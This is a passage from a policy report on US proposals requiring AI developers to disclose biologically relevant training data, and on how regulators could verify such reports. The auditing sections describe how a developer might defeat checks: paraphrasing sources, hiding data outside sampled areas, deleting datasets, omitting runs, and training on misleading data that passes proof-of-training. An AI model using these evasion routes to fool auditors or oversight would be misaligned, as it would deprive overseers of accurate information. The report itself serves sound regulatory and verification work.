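None of the four bills appears to have become law by early December 2026. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, and Beyer's bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to ConductAtlas. The AI Systems Transparency Act was about ten weeks old in early December. Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes to the FRONTIER Act, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

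The next Congress will be friendlier to regulation. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Beyer will help lead a new bipartisan group of House members on AI safety. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But after AI systems broke into other companies' computers over the summer, much of the pressure is for incident reports and independent testing. In their letter to the Senate, the advocacy groups ask for mandatory standards and audits and do not mention training data.

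Democrats will also need Republican help because they will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. All four bills began with at least one Republican sponsor, and Trahan would give up that advantage if she went ahead without Obernolte.

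## Specifying the report: from dataset lists to biochemical tasks

If Congress created a reporting duty, an agency would have to write the form. Beyer's bill would require a "sufficiently detailed" summary and let the FTC decide what that means. The summary could be anything from a few ticked boxes to a list of several billion web pages. The FTC would mainly have to decide how finely the report divides the training data (its granularity).

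### Four levels of detail

Protein structure prediction is a useful test case because it is harmless and easy to define. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The task is to predict the shape from the order of the amino acids, and drug designers use the results to see where a medicine might attach. The table gives invented entries for a model trained on this task. The Protein Data Bank, in the dataset row, is a public archive of known structures.

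| Level | What the developer might write | What an official would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Broad type** | "Text; biological data" | The model learned from some biological records | Whether the records concerned proteins at all |
| **Dataset** | "Protein Data Bank, March 2026 copy" | The model had known structures to learn from | Whether it practised predicting them, and how much |
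| **Document** | One line for every protein record and article | Which organisms' proteins the developer used or left out | What the model had to do with each record |
| **Task** | "Structure from sequence: 200,000 proteins, each used 12 times" | How much the model practised | How good it became |

The dataset and task rows differ more than they appear to, because a developer can use one dataset to train models for several tasks. Two developers could submit identical dataset lists even though one trained a model to predict a protein's shape from its sequence and the other trained a model to propose a sequence that will fold into a chosen shape, which is a step towards designing new proteins.

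A dataset list would show the same 66 names for Google DeepMind's two types of drug-discovery model, prediction and chat, even though drug discovery made up a much smaller share of the chat models' training data. Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025), in *TxGemma*, rewrote the records in a public collection of 66 datasets as questions, such as whether a given molecule can cross from the blood into the brain. They trained their prediction models on these questions for 67 billion tokens. They trained two chat models for the same number of tokens, but only 30% of that mixture was about drug discovery and the rest was general instruction data. If the 30% was measured in tokens, the chat models were trained on about 20 billion tokens of drug-discovery material, less than a third as much as the prediction models.

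A list of documents would be far too long to read. It would also be less precise than it seems, because a single document can cover several subjects. One of the web pages that Rathi and Radford used to train their medical classifier is about water-saving hydroponic farming and mentions E. coli and salmonella in passing, but a document count has to include or exclude the whole page.

Developers still need document-level records to calculate totals for each task, because nobody can work out the tasks from a list of broad types. It makes sense to require developers to keep the detailed records and submit the totals.

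### The case for a short form

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) makes the best argument for asking for less. It proposes that governments keep a national register of the most advanced models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration keeps registers of medical devices and food facilities. Developers would register a model before releasing it and confirm or update the entry twice a year.

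The register would record the number of training tokens to within 5%, and developers would choose the types of data from a list. One option covers genetic, biological or bioinformatics data, and another covers properties, such as toxicity, of chemicals or biological products. At first, developers would not have to name their sources.

McKernon and colleagues give practical reasons for stopping there. Datasets are so large that developers may struggle to describe where everything came from, and companies already worried about rivals and lawsuits would probably resist a demand for detail strongly enough to delay or derail the register.

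That argument is serious because Congress has not yet passed any version of the duty. A short form would also let an official identify every registered model trained on biological records, which nobody in government can do now.

But the form would not distinguish between the two developers imagined earlier, one of which trained a model to summarise clinical trials and the other to diagnose failed experiments. Both might tick only "text". The 5% margin of error is also a problem, because for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens it amounts to 500 billion tokens. If the model had learned from 100 million tokens about a particular biochemical task, the permitted error would be 5,000 times the size of the material an official wanted to know about. McKernon and colleagues chose the margin to relate the overall amount of data to a model's size and general ability, and it is reasonable for that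 purpose.

### Listing everything biological

Kolt and colleagues go to the other extreme. In the biosecurity table of their reporting framework, they ask for a list of all biology-related data used in training, including papers, experimental protocols and datasets from any field of the life sciences. Only government would receive the list.

For a model trained on protein sequences, the list might fit on a page. For a general language model, it would include a vast number of web pages on subjects from vaccines to houseplants, and the developer would first have to decide which count as biology. Kolt and colleagues present the table as a set of examples, so it should not be judged as a draft law. But if an agency copied the wording into a rule, it would end up with either a list too long to read or a long argument over what the rule covers.

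Under another, more promising item in the same table, developers would describe how they optimised a model for particular biological abilities, such as analysing genetic sequences or predicting how a host and a pathogen interact, and how they taught it to use specific biological software. Kolt and colleagues also want descriptions of training objectives, including reward functions, which are the rules for scoring a model's attempts. Because developers would have to describe what they were trying to teach, their answers would cover the practice tasks that a list of papers leaves out.

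Kolt and colleagues' framework has detailed tables only for cybersecurity and biosecurity, so an agency would have to write its own for chemistry.

Developers have already thought about training data in a similar way. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, discusses what companies should disclose about biological safety tests. It puts the specific data that made a model better at a biological test in its most private category, which relevant government agencies might see when appropriate. To report that data, a company would need to connect some of its data to an ability it was trying to improve, which is most of what a task-level report requires.

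### Sorting data by risk

A regulator could shorten the list by asking only about the data most likely to matter. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels, which are the most developed attempt to identify that data.

The five tiers sort data by what a model could learn from it. The bottom tier holds everything the other four do not name. The second, which is the lowest restricted tier, covers data that would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi. The third covers data on the behavior of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, including which species they infect. The fourth covers data on similar properties of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread. The top tier covers data on variants more dangerous than the natural forms. The second tier consists mainly of sequences and structures,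 while the higher tiers add laboratory measurements of what a virus does.

Bloomfield and colleagues designed the tiers to control who can obtain newly created data, and they do not propose a form for AI developers. But a regulator could adapt the tiers by asking developers how many records they used from each of the upper four. Many drug-discovery companies could probably just answer "none".

The tiers and a task list would record different things. Someone who trains a model to predict the structures of human enzymes uses bottom-tier data. If they add structures from animal viruses, the task stays the same but the data moves up a tier. Both would be worth asking for with biological models, because in the experiments by Maiwald and colleagues a small amount of data on human viruses mattered far more than its volume suggested.

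The tiers are less useful outside virology. All four restricted tiers describe viruses, so data on bacteria, toxins and industrial chemicals goes in the unrestricted bottom tier with everything else.

The definitions are also too loose for a legal duty, as Bloomfield and colleagues partly acknowledge. Each restricted tier covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain properties, yet they criticise existing US research rules for using the same wording, because people apply such standards inconsistently. They propose that an independent board of experts write objective rules naming the virus families, types of data and quantities in each tier. Scientists would classify their own data with a simple tool, reviewers would confirm the result by a guaranteed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. Without those rules, two developers could honestly put the same dataset in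 different tiers.

Support for the tiers is easy to overstate. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues make the more modest claim that the researchers backed data controls at a conference, and that the tiers are an attempt to help design such controls. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), written by many of the same people, calls what the researchers endorsed an "entreaty".

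A University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal asked in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) how it would have worked early in that outbreak. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so a reporting rule would need to account for changes in the tiers. A developer that trained a model during an outbreak and filed its report a year later would have to know which version of the tiers to use, so every report should state the version and its date.

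### Building a report around tasks

None of these proposals explains how to count training material by task. But researchers have developed most of the parts of such a method for other purposes, and an agency could combine them.

The agency would start by agreeing on a list of tasks with developers and independent scientists. Tasks are clearer when defined by what the model receives, what it must produce and how the developer scores the result. A label such as "protein science" is too vague, because one company would count textbook chapters and another would count only laboratory data. The 66 drug-discovery tasks that Wang and colleagues used already have roughly this form, since each question includes an instruction, some background and an answer in a set format. They mostly concern the properties of molecules, proteins and treatments, so the agency would have to add tasks that test laboratory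 skills, such as finding the mistake in a failed procedure.

The list should consist of ordinary scientific tasks, because a list of the steps in making a weapon would itself be a hazard, and few developers would have anything to report under it. The agency would also need to answer questions quickly when a developer could not tell whether an exercise belonged on the list.

The developer would then label its data. Records in biological databases usually name the molecule and the organism it came from, so much of that work is already done. Ordinary text is harder. *Organize the Web* (2025) explains that labelling an entire web-scale collection with a large language model is extremely expensive. It instead used large models to label a sample and trained much smaller classifiers to imitate them, first on a million labels from a cheaper model and then on 80,000 from a better one. The classifiers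 then labelled a collection of 200 billion tokens by topic and format.

Essential AI, a San Francisco company, did the same on a larger scale. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes labelling 23.6 billion web documents, or 24 trillion tokens, using a subject scheme modelled on the one libraries use to shelve books. The company measured how well its main labelling model agreed with two others, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.88 for a broad subject such as science, 0.81 for a narrower one such as mathematics and 0.64 for a very narrow one such as algebra.

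A biochemical task may be narrower than algebra, so a report that demanded fine distinctions could easily be less reliable than one with fewer categories. The figures may also make the labels look more accurate than they are, because the reference answers came from AI models and not from human experts in the subject. An agency could use the figures to decide how long the task list should be. If two competent labellers often disagree about whether a passage concerns predicting a protein's shape or predicting its stability, the form should combine the two tasks.

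Even a correct label gives only a passage's topic. Rathi and Radford note that topic is a proxy for whether the passage improves the model's ability.

The report should next count the training data, with tokens for text and records for structured data in separate columns, because a model learns different things from a thousand words about the history of protein research than from a thousand words of protein sequence. It should also state how many times the model went through the data. Wang and colleagues had 7,080,338 training examples and went through them 12 times, so their prediction models processed about 85 million examples, including repeats.

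The last part of the report covers what the developer added after pre-training. For worked examples, it could give the number used for each task. For practice tasks, it would need the number of problems, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) shows that a developer can supply a good deal of this. It introduces ether0, a language model with 24 billion parameters that learned to design, complete, modify and synthesise molecules. Part of its training was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, and its developers decided to publish the scoring rules with the model. They also warned that ether0 would probably do poorly on inorganic chemistry, such as generating crystal structures, because it had learned mainly from descriptions of organic molecules. With a good task report, an official could predict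 similar weaknesses in a model whose developer had given no such warning.

The scoring rule should have its own line in the report because it can change what a model learns from a task. Two developers might both report a million attempts at modifying a drug molecule. If one rewarded its model for making the drug easier to absorb and the other for making it cheaper to manufacture, the models would have learned different skills.

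For examples written by another model, developers should report which model wrote them and which tasks they cover. A model can depend on several earlier ones. Wang and colleagues, for example, built on the two smaller Gemma 2 models, which Google trained partly by having them imitate another model. As under Beyer's bill, developers could link to the earlier models' reports instead of repeating them.

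An invented report for a general model with extra scientific training might look like this.

| Task | Text about it in pre-training | Worked examples added later | Practice attempts | Share of examples written by other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | 2 billion tokens | 50,000 | None | None |
| Predicting a compound's toxicity | 400 million tokens | 1.2 million | None | 10% |
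| Diagnosing a failed experiment | 100 million tokens | 20,000 | 6 million | 80% |

An official who saw only the pre-training column would put failed experiments last. With the whole table, they would probably start with failed experiments and ask which model wrote most of the examples. They would still need to test the trained model, because training on many examples of a task does not guarantee that a model can do it.

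### Finding a rare subject in a very large corpus

The pre-training column is the hardest to fill in. Suppose a developer has a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, of which 100 million, or one in every 100,000, concern diagnosing failed experiments. The developer builds a detector that finds 90% of the relevant tokens and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

Despite the detector's apparent accuracy, its result is almost useless. It finds 90 million relevant tokens but also wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, which is about 10 billion tokens. Under 1% of the flagged tokens are relevant, so a developer that reported the total would overstate the amount of relevant material about a hundredfold.

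Now suppose the developer runs a second detector, with the same error rates, on only the flagged text. If the two detectors' errors are independent, about 91 million tokens remain, of which 81 million (89%) are relevant. Together, the detectors have missed 19 million relevant tokens.

The total is close to the true figure partly by luck, because the false alarms make up for some of the misses. But a developer that knew the error rates could correct for both. It would subtract the 10 million expected false alarms and divide the rest by 81%, the share of relevant text that both detectors flag, to get 100million. This correction would fail with a single detector, because if the false-alarm rate were 0.101% instead of 0.1%, the detector would flag another 100 million irrelevant tokens and the corrected estimate would more than double. The same error would barely change the estimate from two detectors.

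The result depends on the detectors making different mistakes, which they may not do. Two classifiers trained on the same large model's labels will tend to misclassify the same passages. If the second detector also flagged a tenth of the first one's false positives, about a billion irrelevant tokens would remain and only 7.5% of the final total would be relevant. The detectors could also miss certain kinds of relevant text systematically. Detectors trained on published articles might miss laboratory notebooks or forum posts, which could be the most useful texts in the corpus for a task like diagnosing failed experiments.

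O'Brien and colleagues' less strict filter paired a list of terms with a trained classifier, and using different kinds of checks should help. But a safety filter is poorly suited to counting, because removing too much is acceptable in a filter. The term list alone flagged about one document in 12, so a developer that reported everything such a list flagged could declare hundreds of billions of tokens as biological threat material when most of them were not.

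An agency should also ask for both error rates, because either one alone can mislead. Essential AI compared two ways of finding mathematics pages in a sample of the web, and each found about 98% of the pages on a set of known mathematics sites. One method selected 0.5% of the sample, while the other, a simple classifier with a very low threshold, selected 47.9%. A developer using either method could truthfully say that it catches about 98% of the relevant pages.

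For these reasons the form should ask for a range instead of an exact count of pre-training text. A developer could honestly answer "between 50 and 200 million tokens," and that would be enough to distinguish the model from one trained on 10 billion.

### What labelling costs, and who can afford it

Computing is the cheaper part. Essential AI labelled its 24 trillion tokens with a small model in about 90,000 chip-hours, using 512 processors for about a week. At that rate, labelling 10 trillion tokens would take about 37,500 chip-hours and cost a little over $110,000, assuming a price of $3 per chip-hour.

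The two-stage method is inexpensive because only the first stage has to process every document. The larger model that Essential AI used to produce its training labels processed 1.4 documents a second on each chip. Running it over all 10 trillion tokens would take nearly two million chip-hours and cost almost $6 million. Running it over only the 10 billion tokens the small model flagged would take about 2,000 chip-hours and cost $6,000, if the flagged documents were of average length, which is a very small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

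Staff time is likely to cost more. Staff have to check a sample of labels by hand, settle disputes about what counts as each task, and ask contractors what was in the practice tasks they sold. Essential AI estimates that building a detector for a single subject in the usual way takes weeks to months, while searching a collection that already has good subject labels takes hours to days. An agency would therefore cause much less work by keeping one task list for several years than by adding a few tasks every few months.

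For small developers, the burden depends on what they build. Many adapt a model that another company trained. They usually do not have its pre-training data, so they could not label it. These developers should have to report only what they added and name the model they started from.

Other developers train language models on public collections of web text, and it would be wasteful for each of them to label the same pages. Essential AI released its labels along with its data and expects other users to benefit from that one-time expense. A federal agency could pay for biochemical labels on the most widely used public collections, and any developer could then cite the published figures for the parts it used. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly want Congress to fund a secure computing platform so that small laboratories can comply with the rules on access to sensitive data. Shared labels would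 also make reports easier to compare, because differences between two companies' figures would be less likely to result from their using different detectors.

A start-up that trains a protein model on public databases would not need a text detector. Its report could fit on a page, listing the name and version of each database, the filters applied, the number of records in each restricted tier, and the training tasks with the number of repeats. Most of this should already be in the code that loads the data.

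## Checking that a report is complete and true

Suppose a developer enters "None" when asked how much practice its model had at diagnosing failed experiments, but the model attempted six million such problems during reinforcement learning. The answer could be a mistake, a convenient reading of the question or a lie, and each would leave different evidence.

Mistakes usually start with poor records. A contractor may have built the problems, the engineer who ran the training may have left, and the job may appear in the log only as a number. Reconstructing a model's history can be slow. In *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance*, Wang, Norozi Iranzad and colleagues (2024) spent more than 60 hours reading papers and technical reports in many formats, and found four medical models that depended on PLIP, an image model that may have learned from a web collection later found to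 contain child abuse images. A developer has better access to its own files, but far more files to search. If poor records are the cause, two employees who calculate the same total from the logs will probably get different answers, and the errors will overstate the total about as often as they understate it.

A company that reads the question narrowly might file the six million attempts under "general reasoning" and count only the problems its staff had labelled as biology. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a subtler version of this problem in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*: nobody has a firm definition of what it means for a document to be in a training set. If a developer had another model paraphrase virology papers and then trained on the paraphrases, an inspector searching for sentences from the papers would find nothing. An auditor can uncover a narrow reading by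 asking for the written definitions and search terms behind each figure.

Signs of concealment would include an internal presentation with the true number, logs deleted after the agency's request arrived, and omissions that all favour the company.

### Outside records and sworn answers

The easiest checks need no access to the developer's computers. An official can compare the report with the company's system cards, research papers and sales material, then with its purchase records. An invoice for 5,000 laboratory problems would cast doubt on an answer of "None", although the company might have bought the problems and never used them. Purchase records would not show tasks that the developer's own staff wrote. Shen and colleagues expect that some challenges to false disclosures will have to come from data vendors and workers who know what they supplied.

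Regulators could also compare the report with the developer's computing bills, because the amount of training data gives a rough idea of how much computing a model of a given size needed. If the developer paid for much more computing than the reported data explains, regulators would have reason to ask why. The explanation may be innocent, since developers train many versions of a model and release only some of them. This method is also far too coarse to detect small omissions. If a model learned from 10 trillion tokens, an extra 100 million about one biochemical task would raise the bill by about 0.001%.

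The next step is to question people under oath. The engineers who ran the training usually know more than the executive who signed the report, and an investigator can interview them separately and compare their accounts.

Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison if the statement matters to the agency's work. The FTC Act separately makes it a crime to wilfully make a false statement in a report that the Act requires. The maximum fine is only $5,000, but the maximum prison term is three years, which would probably matter more to the official who signs the report. The Justice Department would have to bring the case and prove what that official knew, so these laws offer little protection against careless mistakes.

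They may not cover an answer based on a narrow reading of the question either. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a film producer under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true, but did not mention that he had had a personal one too. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads, and it is the questioner's job to press for a direct reply. An agency should therefore avoid asking how much "biology training" a model received. It could instead ask how many problems required the model to find a mistake in a laboratory procedure, whatever the staff called those problems.

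Civil penalties can cover careless errors as well as lies, but they deter a company that cares only about money only if they are large enough given the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false report protects a dataset worth $50 million, and the law sets the same fine for a false report as for a missing one. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a year of minimum fines would come to $365 million, so such a company would be better off telling the truth if it faced more than a 14% chance of getting caught. Under Beyer's bill, the fines would come to about $18 million, and lying would be more profitable even if the company were certain to get caught.

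Punishing only omissions would encourage over-reporting. Shen and colleagues note that after the United States required labels to disclose sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because listing it was less risky for companies than omitting it. Developers could likewise declare every doubtful document as biochemical, which would make their reports useless for choosing which models to test.

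### Sampling the stored data

An auditor with access to the stored training data can check the report against the documents themselves. A federal court has set some precedent for such access by letting copyright owners inspect OpenAI's training data. The auditor should draw a random sample of documents, mostly from those the developer labelled irrelevant, because any omissions would be there.

Suppose the auditor draws 1,000 documents from that part and finds none that are relevant. If a share *p* of the documents were relevant, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3 divided by *n*, which is 0.3% for 1,000 documents. Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. If the true share were any higher, the chance of finding no relevant documents would be below 5%.

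A general model's training data might contain 10 billion documents, so a bound of 0.3% would rule out only omissions of more than 30 million documents. If the developer had missed 100,000 relevant documents, or 0.001% of the total, about 99 out of 100 audits that each sampled 1,000 documents would find none of them.

To bring the upper bound down to 0.001%, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 documents and find no relevant ones. At a minute each, this would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If the readers missed a fifth of the relevant documents they read, they would have to read about 375,000. Even if they found none, the upper bound would still allow for 100,000 relevant documents.

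The auditor can do much better by searching where relevant material is most likely to be. Suppose 1% of the documents come from scientific sites and laboratory forums, and these include 90,000 of the 100,000 that the developer missed. The missed documents would then make up 0.09% of that group, so a random sample of about 3,300 from it would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading the sample would take less than two weeks. But this only works if the auditor guesses correctly where the material is, and a developer that wanted to hide something could put it elsewhere.

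Post-training material is easier to audit because there is much less of it. Six million attempts might involve only a few thousand distinct problems, and an auditor could read all of those problems, along with the program that scored the attempts.

All of this assumes that the stored data is what the model learned from. A dishonest developer could delete a dataset before the auditor arrived. One defence is to record a hash of each dataset when training begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code. *AIBoMGen* (2026) introduces a system that does this automatically and signs the hashes of the dataset and the finished model, so a verifier can later confirm that neither has changed. The prototype handles only tables and images, and a developer could defeat it by training on a hidden dataset outside the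 system.

### Testing the model for traces of its data

Membership inference estimates whether a model was trained on a particular text. Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than other text, so the tester measures how well the model predicts each word and compares the result with its results on similar text it was not trained on. The advantage for a regulator is that the developer does not have to hand over its training data.

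The simple versions barely work on large language models. In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six published methods on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They measured the chance that a method would rate a text the model had been trained on as more familiar than one it had not, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

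Earlier studies had reported much better results, largely because their comparisons were unfair. A popular test compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017, which the model had been trained on, with articles from 2023 onwards, which it had not. Writing about the world changes in six years, so a simple program that counted words could identify 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones, without using the model. *CheckMIABench* avoided this problem by using a version of each model saved partway through training. It compared texts drawn at random from all the data used before that point with texts drawn from the data still to come. The developer had shuffled all the data before training, so the only systematic difference was whether the model had been trained on the texts yet.

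More powerful methods do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on different random halves of a collection of web text. For any given text, they could then judge whether the target model behaved more like the models trained on it or the models that were not. In ordinary conditions, with each text used once, the scores stayed below 0.7. The score for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters, was only 0.553.

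The scores rose when a model trained on the same text more than once. For one small model, the score was 0.620 after one pass through the data and 0.744 after two passes through half as much data. This is encouraging for biochemical reporting, because developers often repeat small specialist datasets. The drug-discovery models in *TxGemma*, for example, went through their training examples 12 times. But Hayes and colleagues used 128 comparison models for each test. If a frontier model costs $100 million to train, 128 similar ones would cost $12.8 billion.

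A regulator might have more success checking which model a developer started from. Models predict recent training examples better than early ones, and traces of the original order survive later training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this to test more than 40 models that others had adapted from a few public ones. The test checked whether each adapted model was better at predicting the later examples in its parent's training data than the earlier ones. In all but six cases, an unrelated model would have produced such a strong pattern by chance no more than about once in 100 million tries.

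This test could catch a company that claimed to have trained a model from scratch but had adapted someone else's and left all of the original model's training out of its report. The tester needs the order in which the original model learned its examples, so that model's developer would have to cooperate. The test also wouldn't show what the company added afterwards.

A more direct test is to give a model the beginning of a document and see whether it can recite the rest. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (Neel and Chang, 2023) describes an early study that recovered 600 memorised passages from GPT-2. A long, distinctive match is much stronger evidence than a slightly raised familiarity score, but a failure to recite proves little, because models learn from much text that they cannot reproduce. Even a match is not conclusive, since Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models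 completed, word for word, passages that were not in their training data, apparently by stitching together fragments from elsewhere.

Shen and colleagues suggest that data owners could make such tests more reliable by planting canaries, unique markers that a model would be very unlikely to produce unless it had been trained on the data. A federal agency that runs a controlled virology database could add harmless canaries, such as invented record numbers, and check whether a model can produce them. The agency would have to add them before developers obtained the data, and a careful developer might find and remove them.

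### Proving which data produced a model

With full access to a developer's data, weights and code, an auditor could in principle retrain the model and check whether the result matched. But retraining would cost as much as the original training, and small hardware variations mean that two identical runs never end with exactly the same weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a cheaper method called proof of training data.

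The developer first calculates a hash of the whole dataset and uses it to set the model's starting weights and the order of the training data. Changing one character in the dataset would change both, which makes it very hard to invent a different dataset afterwards that fits the finished model. During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals.

The auditor then tests a small sample of the data from each interval. A model briefly fits its most recent examples especially well, so each checkpoint should show a jump in familiarity with the data that came just before it. The auditor also measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, and retrains any interval that looks suspicious. If the auditor samples 1% of the data, the familiarity and ordering tests require about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any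 retraining.

Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and 18 checkpoints. The familiarity test could detect when they had left as little as 5% of the declared data out of training. It could not detect extra data, because an auditor cannot test a model's familiarity with documents the auditor does not know about. But when they added undeclared computer code equal to 5% of the data in one interval, the weights moved unusually far, and retraining on the declared data alone gave a noticeably different result.

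That addition came to about 0.3% of the run. The 100 million tokens about failed experiments in the earlier example were 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token run, a share nearly 300 times smaller. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss a modest addition confined to a few intervals. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own attempts during training, so nobody can fix the data in advance. The best-known proof therefore does not work for the practice tasks that a biosecurity regulator would most want to check.

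Newer work narrows some of these gaps. *OVIG* (2026) is designed for companies that hire a contractor to do post-training. It repeats the declared procedure to measure how much the results normally vary, and treats larger differences as signs that the contractor departed from the procedure. A regulator would have a harder task, because the suspect would be the company that owns the model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident log of everything a model learns from, which a verifier could search to confirm that a given item was or was not used. Confirming that an item was not used requires access to the training data as well as the model.

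*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, lists how to prove that a developer did not use a given dataset as an open problem, and the requirement for full access suggests that this is still hard. In theory, a developer could avoid giving such access by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. But *ZKPROV* (2025) reports that proving a whole training process this way generally takes too much computation for large language models, and it offers a way to prove only where a model's dataset came from.

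Even a perfect proof of training would establish only which data the developer used. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) shows that someone can construct misleading training data and then train on it honestly, so the proof would pass. An auditor would still have to read some of the data to know whether the developer had described it correctly.

A developer could also omit an entire training run from its report. Power meters might help detect this, since training produces a regular rhythm in a data centre's electricity use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) caught at least 96% of undisguised runs in simulation. A meter can show that a company was training a model, but not what the training data was about.

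### Who could do the checking

These checks need different skills. Lawyers and investigators routinely compare invoices and question witnesses. Sampling requires a statistician to choose the sample, an engineer to retrieve the documents from a large storage system, and biologists to judge their contents. Retraining part of a model requires machine-learning researchers and hardware similar to the developer's. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could do some of the retraining itself and save checkpoints more often, so that the remaining pieces are small enough for the auditor to repeat.

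Kolt and colleagues want a recipient agency to have security, expertise, resources and independence, a mix they call a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. The FTC already has the authority to obtain records and sworn answers, and it employs some technologists who could help its lawyers write precise questions and spot contradictions. But the technologists would need outside help to judge whether a problem about cell cultures counts as a biochemical task.

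The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, is better suited to the technical work because its staff already test models. It has relied largely on voluntary agreements with developers, so Congress would have to give it, or another part of the department, the power to demand training data. The center could also develop standard sampling methods, so that a clean result meant the same thing in every audit.

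Neither agency could easily hire enough people. Shen and colleagues say that government agencies have few AI experts, if any, and cite food labelling as a warning. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48% of randomly sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both the FDA and the Agriculture Department later gave up random checks, even though they employ many scientists and measuring a vitamin is far easier than searching 10 billion documents. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

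Accredited outside auditors could supply more staff, and the FRONTIER Act would create licensed assessors with access to the largest developers' records. Audit firms could pay higher salaries than the government and gain experience across several companies. But if a developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason not to look too hard. Congress could reduce this incentive by letting the agency assign auditors and charge developers a fee. The agency could also repeat a few audits each year without warning, drawing new samples from the same data. It could then withdraw the licence of any auditor that had missed problems the agency's staff could find.

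## Protecting trade secrets and hazardous information in the report

A report accurate enough for a regulator would also help a rival developer, and parts of it might help someone plan an attack. US law protects companies' commercial secrets fairly well but has few rules for information that is sensitive only because it is dangerous.

### What a rival could learn

The fullest public statement of the developers' objection is xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asks a judge to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, the state's training-data law. xAI claims trade secrets in where its datasets come from, how large they are and how its engineers clean them. In its example, most developers building a legal model would think of using courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source might get a better model, and rivals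 who found out would collect the same material. Even a mixture of public sources can be a trade secret, because finding a good mixture takes work.

This argument is stronger against a report organised by task than against a summary of sources. If a developer reported six million practice attempts at diagnosing failed experiments, a rival could copy the plan without running the trials that led to it. A start-up that trains a protein model on public archives may have little to protect except its filters, its scoring rules and the number of times it repeats each dataset.

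The usual reply is that giving a regulator a confidential report is not the same as publishing it. A company can share a trade secret with employees and contractors in confidence without losing its rights, and xAI's own evidence of secrecy consists largely of confidentiality agreements and limits on file access. Those protections can fail too. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer over trade secrets (PPC Land, 2026). Reporting to a regulator would add another place from which a secret could leak, so the strength of the reply depends on how well the regulator protects the information.

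### What the FTC must keep secret

Section 6(f) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 46(f)) lets the agency publish information it has collected when that is in the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. Section 21 (15 U.S.C. 57b-2) is stricter about material that a company is compelled to hand over in an investigation. Without the company's consent, only authorised FTC staff may examine it. The agency's rules extend this access to consultants and contractors who promise in writing to keep the material secret. If a company marks something confidential and the FTC disagrees, the agency must give at least ten days' notice before releasing it, and the company can ask a court to block the release. An FTC employee who makes such information public without authority commits a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

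The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records unless an exemption applies. Section 21 exempts everything a company supplies in response to a civil investigative demand, but it covers a report filed for a Section 6(b) study only if the FTC was also looking for violations. Otherwise, the agency would have to rely on Section 6(f) and the general exemption for confidential commercial information to withhold the report. Section 6(b) is the better tool for studying several developers, but it protects what they submit slightly less.

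The general exemption is still broad. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper wanted to know how much individual grocery stores took in food stamps. The Supreme Court held that the exemption covers business information that the owner keeps private and the government has promised to keep private, even without proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary. Training records that a developer keeps private would probably qualify.

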